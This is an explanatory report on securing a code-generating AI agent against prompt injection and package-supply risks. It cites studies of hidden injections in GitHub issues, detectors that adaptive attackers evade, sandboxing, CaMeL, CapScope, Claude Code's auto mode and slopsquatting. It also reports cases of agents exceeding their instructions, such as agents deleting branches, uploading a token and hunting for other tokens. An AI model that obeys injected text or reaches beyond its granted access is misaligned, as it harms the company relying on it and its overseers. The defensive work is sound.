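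### A procedure for incoming requests

Before the agent builds anything, a company can identify who wrote each request, assign a trust level, extract the requirements into fixed fields, and then get a second person to approve anything that extends what the product can reach.

The author's identity should come from the login system, never from the text, because several of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found posed as notes from a project's maintainers. An established account is also little proof of trustworthiness, because the median attacking account was 2.8 years old, and Przymus and colleagues point out that attackers can buy fake identities.

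A ticket may have several authors. GitHub copies a project's issue template into each new issue, so the template's words appear under the name of whoever opened the issue. In 60% of the items that Nakibly and Babo's software flagged, all the hidden text came from a template. The retailer's ticket form could have a separate box for quoted material, where the clerk would paste the complaint and record who wrote it.

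Three trust levels are probably enough for most teams. Some authors may give orders, so their requirements can go to the agent. Others may report problems, and a trusted employee decides whether a report becomes a requirement. Everything else is reference material, which the agent may consult for facts. If nobody can separate a document's passages by author, the whole document gets the level of its least trusted author.

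Controlling who can start the agent is a weaker rule than controlling which sources may give it orders, although the two are easy to confuse. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes an OpenAI workflow that labels new issues for its Codex project. The workflow uses an action with an option to restrict who may run it, but puts the issue's title and body directly into the agent's prompt. A trusted user can therefore start an agent that reads a stranger's words, as happened with Copilot in Guan's demonstration.

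A file's trust level also depends on whether the project has accepted it. A rule file is only a contributor's proposal until someone with authority merges it. *GitInject* (2026) tested eleven attacks on live workflows with agents from four providers. The main structural failure was that agents treated configuration files in unmerged pull requests as the project's own guidance.

The next step is to turn the request into a form. For the refund agent, the fields would be its purpose, the tables it reads, the tables it changes (none), the places it sends data (one queue), the packages it needs and its permissions. If a model fills in the form, that model should have no tools, and most fields should accept only values from a list, such as the names of existing tables. The code-generating agent then works from the form and the trusted author's description, without the pasted complaint.

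A hostile ticket can still influence the model that fills in the form. Nakibly and Babo warn that a model's verdict is text that an attacker can influence, so it should never be enough on its own to pass a security check. The form should therefore have no "approved" field. An ordinary program compares the completed form with the last approved version, and any new data destination, dependency or permission goes to someone other than the request's author. The product manager's payments table would appear as a new permission and go to whoever is responsible for payment data.

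The approver should see the same text as the agent. Nakibly and Babo found a pull request in the public project pandas-stubs with a plan for AI agents that its author had deliberately hidden from human reviewers. The plan was harmless, but a habit of hiding such plans would make a harmful one harder to notice.

The comparison would miss a request to undo a security fix, because such a request needs no new table, package or permission. One remedy is to add a field listing any security check that the request removes or weakens, and to require approval for those changes too. Przymus and colleagues suggest a related rule, that a repair agent should never reverse a known security fix. They did not test that rule, and neither they nor Nakibly and Babo tested a complete approval process. It is not known how often approvers would accept a bad request.

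### Signed specifications, tickets, public issues and web pages

A digital signature on a specification shows that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this text. If anyone changes a word afterwards, the signature no longer matches. An ordinary ticket lacks this protection, because colleagues may be able to edit it after approval. A signed request can still be unwise, and the signature also covers any outsider's text that the signer pasted in.

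| Source | What the company can establish | What can still go wrong | What the agent may take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed specification | Which key approved the text, and that nobody has changed it since | A dishonest signer, a stolen key, or quoted text from outside | Requirements, with a second approval for any extension of access |
| Internal ticket | Which account wrote it, and perhaps who edited it | Pasted text, later edits, a compromised account | Requirements, if the author is on the list and the quotations are separate |
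| Public issue | Which GitHub account posted it | A fake identity, hidden text, a plausible request for a flaw | A description of a problem, which an employee may turn into a requirement |
| Web page | Usually only the site's address | Anything, including changes between two visits | Facts to check, never orders |

A source called "internal" can contain text written by outsiders. Przymus and colleagues cite a demonstration in which crafted tickets in Jira, a widely used ticket system, triggered actions by an AI system. If customers or suppliers can open tickets, as they can at many companies, the tickets they open belong in the same category as public issues, even though they are stored in the same database as employees' tickets.

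### What cleaning the text can do

A program can do some cleaning mechanically and dependably. It can delete HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that readers never see. It can also remove invisible characters, shorten a title to a fixed length, and reject a date field that contains no date. The program applies these rules without having to understand the text, so the wording can't change how it applies them.

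Nakibly and Babo tested deleting HTML comments as a defense by giving the 43 attacks to five models with simulated tools. Four models never followed the injected instructions. The smallest and fastest, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed them fully or partly in eight cases, and in none after the comments were deleted. This result was almost guaranteed because all 43 attacks were in HTML comments. It shows that deletion works against the hidden attacks that people now post, but it would not have removed Guan's visible titles.

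The better models had a different problem, which was failing to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and to six even after the hidden text was removed. This might be enough for an attacker who only wants to delay a project.

Removing all hidden text and invisible characters also breaks legitimate uses. Nakibly and Babo confirmed hidden text directed at AI in issues, pull requests and comments, and two thirds of it was projects' messages to their own agents. They recommend deleting hidden text from outsiders and keeping it when it comes from the project's own members and bots. Invisible characters need similar care, because Persian and Arabic spelling uses one of them and some emoji depend on others. Of 1,777 project front pages with such characters, only one contained a hidden instruction to an agent.

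Format restrictions are strongest when a field accepts only values from a list, because an attacker then can't write an instruction in it. Length limits protect less, because one sentence is enough to request a harmful change.

Filters that look for suspicious phrases work badly on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of posts for 3,721 such phrases. After they excluded the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. Many came from people reporting vulnerabilities or testing their own defences, so a company that blocked these phrases would block some of its most useful security reports.

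Cleaning the text cannot show whether a plausible sentence is hostile. "Send a copy of each notice to our finance partner" is a normal request if the retailer has such a partner and the finance department asked for it, but it may be an attempt to steal data if it comes from a stranger. The decision to follow it therefore has to depend on who wrote it and on the approval rule.

### Marking untrusted text and ranking sources

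Developers can also tell the model which text not to trust. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Both are easy to add. Against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a common test of agents, attack success rates were as low as 1%.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated such tests on 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using attackers who could adapt. These included more than 500 people in an online competition and automated methods that revise an attack after each failure. The automated attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

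Another approach is to train the model to rank its sources. Maloyan and Namiot summarise a proposal by Wallace and colleagues that ranks the developer's system prompt first, the user's instructions second, and material from tools or outside sources last. Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive attack to test two related defences that train a model to ignore instructions in data. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, and in every case they tried against StruQ.

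Those results are for models from 2025, and newer models resist attacks better. But attacks on Opus 5 succeeded much more often when Anthropic used a stronger attacker, which suggests that training still protects best against familiar attackers.

Even a better-trained model could rank text only by where the harness puts it. If the developer pastes the whole ticket into the request, the customer's complaint gets the developer's rank. Marking and ranking therefore depend on someone separating the sources correctly beforehand.

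### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues also tested four injection detectors, which are usually small language models that screen incoming text. Their automated attacker had access to each detector's decision and confidence score. The attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine business notes, so a detector could not flag them without also flagging many harmless ones.

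A team that looks up these results should use the original paper. Maloyan and Namiot's survey of January 2026 restates them with different numbers, 89% for PIGuard and 78% for Model Armor. It also credits Nasr and colleagues with results for TaskTracker and Instruction Detection, two detectors that are not among the 12 defences they tested. The survey's own totals are inconsistent, with 42 attack techniques in one place and 31 in another, and 18 defences in one place and 12 in another.

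Another type of defence in the original study relies on keeping a secret from the attacker. MELON, one such defence, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text. The automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with it.

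In most 2026 tests, detectors failed once attackers adapted, but how much the attackers gained varied. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), one detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted and none afterwards. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that two widely used detectors let through almost every rewritten attack, but many of those attacks no longer worked on the target model. Only about 15% of attacks on one detector and 17% on the other both evaded detection and succeeded. Nasr and colleagues' attackers tried to evade detection and keep the attack working at the same time, which may explain much of their higher success rate.

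Retraining a detector on the new attacks can help, but it may cause too many false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this with two web-browsing agents and hostile pop-ups. Retraining reduced successful attacks on one agent from 91.5% to zero, but false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. For the other agent, false alarms reached 76.7%. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

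The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of text the detector reads. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that changing only the format altered the false-alarm rate on agents' tool output. A rate measured on chat messages may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on tickets full of error messages and code. A company should measure the rate on its own files, which is easy because it requires no attacker.

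### Alarms among 10,000 inputs

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the retailer's agents read 10,000 inputs, 10 of them hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches nine attacks, misses one, and flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless inputs. Staff then have about 109 alarms to check, and only about one in twelve is a real attack. At five minutes each, this takes about nine hours.

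If the attackers adapt and the detector now catches only one attack in ten, staff still see about 101 alarms. Only one of those alarms is for a real attack, and nine attacks get through. The number of alarms has hardly changed, so nobody would notice from it that the detector had stopped working.

Real filters can be worse than the one in this example. The best filter in Przymus and colleagues' study caught 24 of the 51 hostile bug reports and wrongly flagged three of 100 real issues. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 inputs were hostile, it would catch about five of them and raise about 300 false alarms. Another filter wrongly flagged 34 of the 100 real issues.

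Ten hostile inputs in 10,000 is also a high rate. Nakibly and Babo's figure for hidden attacks is more than 3,000 times lower, and only 32 of the 1,019 items that their software labelled as attacks after the template check were actually attacks. The rate is higher than average for a prominent project. Google's Gemini CLI received at least four hidden attacks in roughly its first 29,000 numbered issues and pull requests, or about one in 7,000.

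Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. A detector's value depends partly on what happens when it raises an alarm. If every alarm stops work until someone investigates, staff will soon ignore the alarms or switch the detector off. An alarm could instead automatically lower the text's trust level. The agent could then still consult the text for facts, but a person would have to restate any requirement in it. A false alarm would take an employee a few minutes at most, and only when the text contains something the company wants built. If the detector misses an attack, a second person must still approve any new permission for the refund agent or any new place for it to send data.

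## Limiting what a misled agent can do while it builds

Approval rules and filters miss some hostile text, and a model may obey what gets through. A team can plan for this by assuming that an injected instruction has already succeeded and asking what the agent could reach. An agent running on a developer's laptop may be able to reach nearly everything the developer can, including other projects, saved passwords and the company's internal network. It can reach much less if it works in a closed environment with a copy of one project.

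Such limits also help when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which the company's own agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

### A disposable workspace with little to steal

The retailer's first step is to give the builder a fresh container or virtual machine for each task, with a copy of the refund project inside, and to destroy it afterwards. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a service that runs AI agents inside a project's automated workflows, uses such temporary environments, according to InfoQ (2026). Anything malicious that the agent installs is deleted with the workspace. But during the session, an injected instruction could make the agent read or alter every file in the workspace and send copies elsewhere.

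The restrictions have to cover every program the agent starts, as well as the agent's own tool calls. Bouras and colleagues give the example of pytest, which tests Python code. Pytest imports the project's modules, so allowing the command also allows whatever those modules do.

Next, the team should keep secrets out of the workspace. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists this as one of four design principles for Agentic Workflows. Guan's three demonstrations worked because the agents could read the keys they published. Agents may also look for secrets unprompted. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent began searching configuration files for other tokens after a login error.

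The refund builder needs a description of the database but no password for it, since it can test its code on a table of made-up data. Its requests to the language model need a key, but a proxy outside the workspace can hold the key and add it to each request. Even with these limits, an injected instruction could make the agent copy the source code, which the retailer may also consider confidential.

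Some jobs need a credential anyway, for example to download packages from a private registry. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete and cover only the necessary resources and operations. If the job takes half an hour, a thief has at most half an hour to use a stolen token, compared with up to three months for a 90-day token. But a theft can take seconds, and until the token expires, an injected instruction could make the agent download any private package the token covers, so its scope matters as much as its lifetime.

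The team can then block all network access except to an allowlist of permitted destinations. The refund builder's list might contain the private registry, the queue's documentation site and the proxy to the model. This prevents the agent from sending source code directly to a stranger's server.

An allowlist protects less if it includes a site where strangers can read what others post. Guan's agents published their secrets on GitHub, which a GitHub workflow can hardly block. Even a request that only fetches a page can carry data out in its URL, so whoever runs the documentation site could receive some of the retailer's code. The site's pages could also contain new injected instructions, because the allowlist doesn't check their content.

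### Reading and publishing as separate jobs

An agent that reads untrusted text does not need permission to publish. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent has read-only access by default. To open a pull request or post a comment, it submits a structured request, which a separate job with write permission carries out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, sets requirements for the gateway between the agent and that job. GitHub also limits which operations the agent can request and how many, and removes secrets from the agent's output.

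In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves that withdrawing tools in this way prevents leaks under certain conditions. The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if injection lets an attacker learn nothing about the user's data that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent.

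One of Dongol's examples is a calendar assistant that is allowed to tell anyone who requests a meeting when its owner is free. If injected text triggers that reply, the assistant still counts as secure, because a genuine request would have revealed the same information. It no longer counts as secure if the injected text also makes it reveal a password-reset code.

Dongol's main theorem is that an agent is secure if a monitor withdraws every tool an injection could use, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. If the monitor waits until the agent has read a hostile email and then a secret, the agent may send the secret before it loses the ability to send messages.

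The proof has been checked by computer, but it holds only under narrow conditions. The agent must fix its plan before reading untrusted text, each injection may cause only one tool call, and when the model obeys an injection must not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. The proof also assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, as coding agents usually do. The theorem covers only leaks, not sabotage of the code.

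If an employee approves "the next message", an injected instruction can use that approval to send a different message. Approving the exact content prevents this substitution, so the retailer's employee should approve one exact version of the pull request, and the publishing job should refuse any other version. An injected instruction could still influence what the agent proposes.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

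CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a 2025 design from Google DeepMind that splits the agent itself. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It does not see untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and calls the tools.
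3. When a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address or a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from it inherit those labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

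Suppose the refund agent's plan includes looking up the queue's address on a web page. Injected text on the page could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it could not add a step that changes the permission policy. The wrong address would be labeled as coming from the web, and the retailer could set a policy that blocks writing such values into a deployment file.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee more exactly in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Untrusted data may affect which of the plan's existing branches runs but cannot add a new one. The policies must handle attacks that only change the data passed to a planned action.

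CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its policies are on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran it with two models, three times on each of 16 banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Without attacks, it completed 18 of 48 runs with each model when policies were on. When policies were off, it completed 32 with one model and 34 with the other.

In the attacked runs that finished, none of 588 attacks succeeded with policies on, and five of 622 succeeded with them off. The policies also cut completed tasks by almost half, which seems too much to give up to stop five attacks from a fixed benchmark. An attacker who knew the plan's weak points would probably succeed more often, which would strengthen the case for the policies. In 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, planning first offered no protection because the user's task already called for the tools that the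 attack needed.

The policies made some tasks impossible. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that tasks failed even without policies because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, although the strongest models lost less performance. This restriction seems especially awkward for coding, where an agent often has to read an error message to determine which file to change. Bouras and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers evaluated it on web and email agents, not coding agents.

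One of Garby and colleagues' tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With policies off, the planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose which tools to call. "Build what the ticket describes" is a similar request. CaMeL offers more protection if the user specifies what to build and the agent uses the ticket only for details.

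The labels can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once the plan inserts it into a longer piece of text, and that it can miss a secret revealed by a branch that did not run. CaMeL has no mathematical proof ruling out such errors. Garby and colleagues built an alternative, Randori, on a system with machine-checked proofs. Depending on the model, Randori completed between 31 and 36 of the 48 runs with its checks on, and the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both successful attacks exploited a feature that lets the planning model declare in advance that certain untrusted data is acceptable. Much of CaMeL's loss in task completion may therefore come from its particular policies.

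CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL. The coordinating agent copied text from a database into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database then made the notification agent send job applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers stopped every attack in their benchmark by passing the data separately from the request, so that the receiving agent's planner never read it.

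A builder of agents faces the same problem when it writes its product's instructions. If the retailer's builder copies a sentence from a web page into the refund agent's instructions, the refund agent will treat it as trusted. CaMeL could prevent this only if the builder's interpreter kept the sentence's label and a policy blocked the builder from writing the sentence into the instructions.

### CapScope fixes permissions for the session

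CapScope, Bouras and colleagues' defence for coding agents, lets the model read untrusted text and change its plan, but fixes its permissions before it opens any file. A separate model call takes the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into an upper limit on the agent's permissions for the whole session. The harness stores the permissions outside the text that the model reads, so that text cannot grant new ones.

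The main agent can delegate work to sub-agents, giving each only part of the session's permissions. For example, one sub-agent can run tests but not edit source code, while another can edit the code to fix bugs. If the test output contains a malicious instruction to change the source code, the sub-agent that reads it doesn't have permission to make the change.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs. They injected an instruction into a README file, AGENTS.md, a skill, a source comment or test output. The requested action looked like ordinary maintenance, such as running one of the project's own utilities. They compared CapScope with three other arrangements, using 75 runs for each.

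| Permissions | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because it covered familiar dangers, such as reading password files, but not the injected actions. The shared policy helped more, but it had to let every agent edit source code even though only one needed to.

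With CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness blocked it in most of them. Three attacks succeeded, all among the 15 runs that delivered the injection through AGENTS.md. An attack can still work if a permission is broader than necessary, or if injected text influences what the main agent delegates.

The test was small and used only one model, Qwen3.5-flash. Large refactoring jobs may need permissions that are harder to predict from file names. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the necessary source file. CapScope also does not keep files confidential, since search commands can read outside the permitted folders, so it needs a sandbox around it.

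At the retailer, a sub-agent that looks up the queue's documentation would have no permission to write files, so injected text on the documentation site could affect only its report. But another sub-agent has to write the refund agent's permission policy, and a misleading report could still lead that sub-agent to include access to the payments table.

### Checking incoming text and outgoing actions

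Claude Code's auto mode evaluates each action instead of fixing permissions in advance. Anthropic designed it to replace most permission prompts, in which the agent stops and asks the user to approve a command.

The defense has two layers. Probes add a warning to any tool result that looks like an injection, and a second model, the classifier, then judges the agent's proposed actions before the harness carries them out. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so hostile text in a web page can't reach it directly and a misled agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

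The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and it reasons at more length only about actions that this first check flags. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | First check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% of harmless actions blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
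| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The 17% figure represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic gave no separate error rate for the probes in this account, though in the Shade results they stopped many attacks and missed others.

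Human approval may stop fewer dangerous commands than Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Willison describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. 13.6% of them refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. Paid testers may be less careful than employees working on their own company's systems, but the gap is large.

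Outside tests are less favourable to auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested it on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The miss rate was 81%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* These requests were deliberately ambiguous and did not test injection, so the figure does not contradict Anthropic's. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 a researcher named Rehberger got past auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four of every five runs. An evaluation commissioned by Anthropic found no successful injections in 72 scenarios, each run ten times, but it did not include Rehberger's attack.

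The classifier does not examine edits to files inside the project, an exemption that matters especially for a code-generating agent. Anthropic expects developers to review these edits through version control. *Measuring the Permission Gate* identifies them as a major cause of the high miss rate. At the retailer, the refund agent's permission policy is a file inside the project. If an injected instruction led the code-generating agent to add the payments table to that policy, the classifier would not examine the change unless the agent made it with a shell command.

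### Harmful lines in permitted files

The exemption shows the main weakness of confinement, which restricts the builder's actions during the build but not what the finished files will do later. Suppose the retailer has adopted every limit described so far. The builder works in a temporary workspace with no production secrets, can reach only three approved destinations, and cannot publish anything itself. An injected instruction could still cause it to add one line to the permission policy, allowing the refund agent to read the payments table.

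The builder is supposed to write that file, so the harness allows the edit and the publishing job opens a pull request. If the reviewer merges it, the refund agent gets the access. A harmful function in the code or a hostile sentence in the refund agent's instructions would pass through the same way.

Checking the files' contents can catch some of these changes. A program could compare the finished policy with the approved form from the previous section, which does not include the payments table. Harmful code is harder to check this way, because a function may use only approved tables and still send notices about one customer's refunds to another customer.

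The builder's code can also run outside the confined workspace before anyone reviews the pull request, because many companies automatically test every proposed change. If those tests run on a machine with production passwords, the code can access the passwords as soon as the pull request opens. The test machine therefore needs the same restrictions as the workspace.

Even so, confinement makes the reviewer's job more manageable, because most of a misled agent's lasting effects have to pass through one pull request, which the company can hold until someone has examined it. An unconfined agent might also leave a hostile program on a laptop, use a stolen token weeks later, or change a project that nobody was watching.

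### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance on agentic AI, which CISA co-wrote. The five countries involved make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend minimum privileges, credentials that expire when the job ends, and isolation of high-risk agents from other systems. Agents should not be able to write to the logs that record their actions. The agencies also recommend separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, similar to separating reading from publishing.

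A person should approve any action where a mistake would cause serious harm. The agencies' examples are system resets, outgoing network connections and deletion of critical records. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In uncertain cases, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. Organisations should give an agent little access at first and extend it in stages as they gain experience.

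Approving each outgoing connection would be impractical for an agent that downloads dozens of packages, and the approval rates in Claude Code suggest that people would soon stop reading the approval prompts. A person could instead approve the network allowlist and review any later additions. This seems to fit the recommendation's purpose, though not quite its wording.

The restriction to low-risk tasks is harder to reconcile with an agent that builds other agents, because writing a permission policy for a customer database is hardly a non-sensitive task. The retailer could come closer to the guidance by letting the builder draft the policy and requiring a person to approve it before it takes effect, though on a strict reading the drafting itself might still be sensitive. The agencies accept that their approach will sometimes make agents less useful, and advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility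 and risk containment over efficiency gains".

### Whether the protection is worth the delay

The basic limits mainly take work to set up and maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability must be configured and anything that needs outside access weakens the isolation. This work should be modest for the refund builder, which needs only three destinations and no production data. A team whose agent has to diagnose faults in live systems would find it much harder to remove secrets and network access.

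With CapScope, the agent completed only four fewer repairs than it did unrestricted, but the average run took more than twice as long. Every run in the test contained an injected instruction, and the model often repeated a request after the harness had refused it. The delay should therefore be shorter on clean tasks, though Bouras and colleagues did not measure by how much. Hostile text is rare in most projects, so a company would face some delay on nearly every task and benefit on very few.

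Whether an extra three minutes per task is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm a single successful attack could do. The delay may not be justified for an agent that corrects spelling in documentation, but it probably is for a builder whose mistakes become another agent's permissions, especially since building a new agent is much rarer than fixing a bug.

Auto mode is the one measure here that seems to save time. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests than users who approve actions manually. Some of this difference may come from the kinds of teams that chose auto mode. The figure is also weak evidence of how auto mode compares with a well-designed sandbox that needs few approvals. The two work well together, since the sandbox limits the damage when auto mode's classifier makes a mistake.

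CaMeL's losses are too large to justify using it for all of the retailer's coding work. It suits smaller jobs whose steps are the same every time, such as filling in the approved form from a ticket. There, the form-filling model, which has no tools, already serves as the quarantined model. The retailer could set the plan once, label every value with its source, and refuse any value from outside text in the fields for permissions and data destinations.

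## Choosing, verifying and pinning dependencies

The refund builder can reach the retailer's private package registry even from a tightly confined workspace, because it needs packages to write and test its code. Code from those packages runs first in the workspace and later inside the refund agent.

An entry on the dependency list can go wrong in four ways, and a control that stops one may not stop another.

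| Failure | What happens | What stops it | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency confusion | The package manager installs an outsider's public package in place of a private one with the same name | A single controlled index, or a rule that ties each name to one source | Checking that the name exists |
| Registered invention | The model invents a package name, and an attacker registers it | A person's approval of each new name, after checks on its history | A hash of the attacker's package |
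| Malicious release | A genuine package's new version contains hostile code | A pin with a hash, and a wait before upgrading | Checking the name, which is correct |
| Vulnerable old version | The agent picks a genuine version with a known flaw | Comparison with a database of known vulnerabilities, then an upgrade | A pin, which keeps the flaw in place |

The last two controls conflict, because a company that upgrades slowly avoids some malicious releases but keeps old flaws longer.

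### How a resolver chooses between two indexes

A package manager finds packages through an index, which is a registry's catalogue of names and versions. The package manager's resolver selects the exact files to install. If the company uses two indexes that both list a package with the same name, the resolver has to select one.

In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed how serious dependency confusion can be. According to Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), he noticed that a public PayPal project listed internal PayPal packages that were not on the public npm registry. He wondered which package would get priority if someone published one there with the same name.

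When a public package had the same name as a private one, many companies' systems installed the public one. MacRumors (2021) reported that Birsan got into the internal systems of more than 35 companies this way, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, without tricking any employee. The companies paid over $130,000 in rewards, according to Willison (2021), who also explained the cause in Python. When a developer gives the package manager pip an extra index, pip checks both indexes and installs the highest version it finds.

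Suppose the refund agent needs the retailer's private queue client, whose latest version is 1.4. Pip searches both the private and the public index for that name, pools the versions that satisfy the dependency list, and installs the highest, with no preference for the company's own registry. If an outsider has published version 50 under the same name on the public index, pip installs it. Requiring exactly version 1.4 excludes version 50, but the outsider can also publish a version 1.4.

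To guard against dependency confusion, a company can reserve its private names by registering empty packages under them on the public registry, though it has to remember to do this for every new name. On npm, it can put its packages in a scope, a prefix under which only the organisation that owns it can publish.

It can also give the package manager a single index that it controls. *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's supply-chain catalogue, lists the pip setting for this, which replaces the default index instead of adding another. According to the entry, it is unclear whether every package manager has an equivalent. The private registry then has to supply public packages too. If it fetches them on demand, the registry has to choose between internal and public sources, so its administrators need an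 explicit rule that packages with internal names never come from outside.

CNCF notes that companies made these fixes one repository or one build at a time. That approach suits a code-generating agent poorly, because the agent keeps creating new projects and writes the container file with the install command. The builder could easily copy an extra index from an old example. The retailer should therefore set the index on the build machines, where the agent cannot edit it, and block the public registries at the network level. A stray setting would then make the build fail.

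### Names that models invent

An outsider can exploit package hallucinations in a similar way, without needing to discover a private package's name. Registering a hallucinated name to catch the people or agents who install it is called slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent packages, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. Vaughan (2026) reports that about 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. An attacker has to know an invented name in advance, so it matters whether models repeat the same names. When the researchers ran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time, according to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution*.

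The high rate for open models is out of date, at least for the best of them. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was in the middle of the group at 4.8%. But the best of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, did no better than the best model in the earlier study (3.59%). All five invented Python packages more often than JavaScript ones.

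These rates are easy to overstate. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as inventions because a Python package's name in an import statement can differ from its name on the registry. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth and reduced the number of names that all five models had invented from 127 to 104. Vaughan still gives 127 and appears to credit it to Spracklen and colleagues.

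Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake for six months, which accidentally tested whether anyone registers such names. In that time, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. Names on the public list were registered no more often than the rest, though the study could have detected only a large difference. One of the new packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers may have reserved some of them. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

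If the refund agent needs five packages and the builder invents 5% of names, the average list contains 0.25 invented names. If someone registers 1.1% of those within six months, a rough estimate is that about one list in 360 contains a newly registered name, and not every such package is hostile. This is a small risk for a company that builds a few agents a year. It could rise quickly if attackers concentrated on the invented names that models repeat most, since one registration can affect users of several models.

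The calculation also leaves out names that someone had registered before the model suggested them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models that run on a developer's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

That limits what several technical defences can achieve. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that retrieval, which means looking up relevant material before the model answers, reduced the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors the model's output as it is produced and aims to eliminate nonexistent names altogether. But a defence that only checks whether a package exists will accept any name an attacker has already registered.

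### An invented name in 237 repositories

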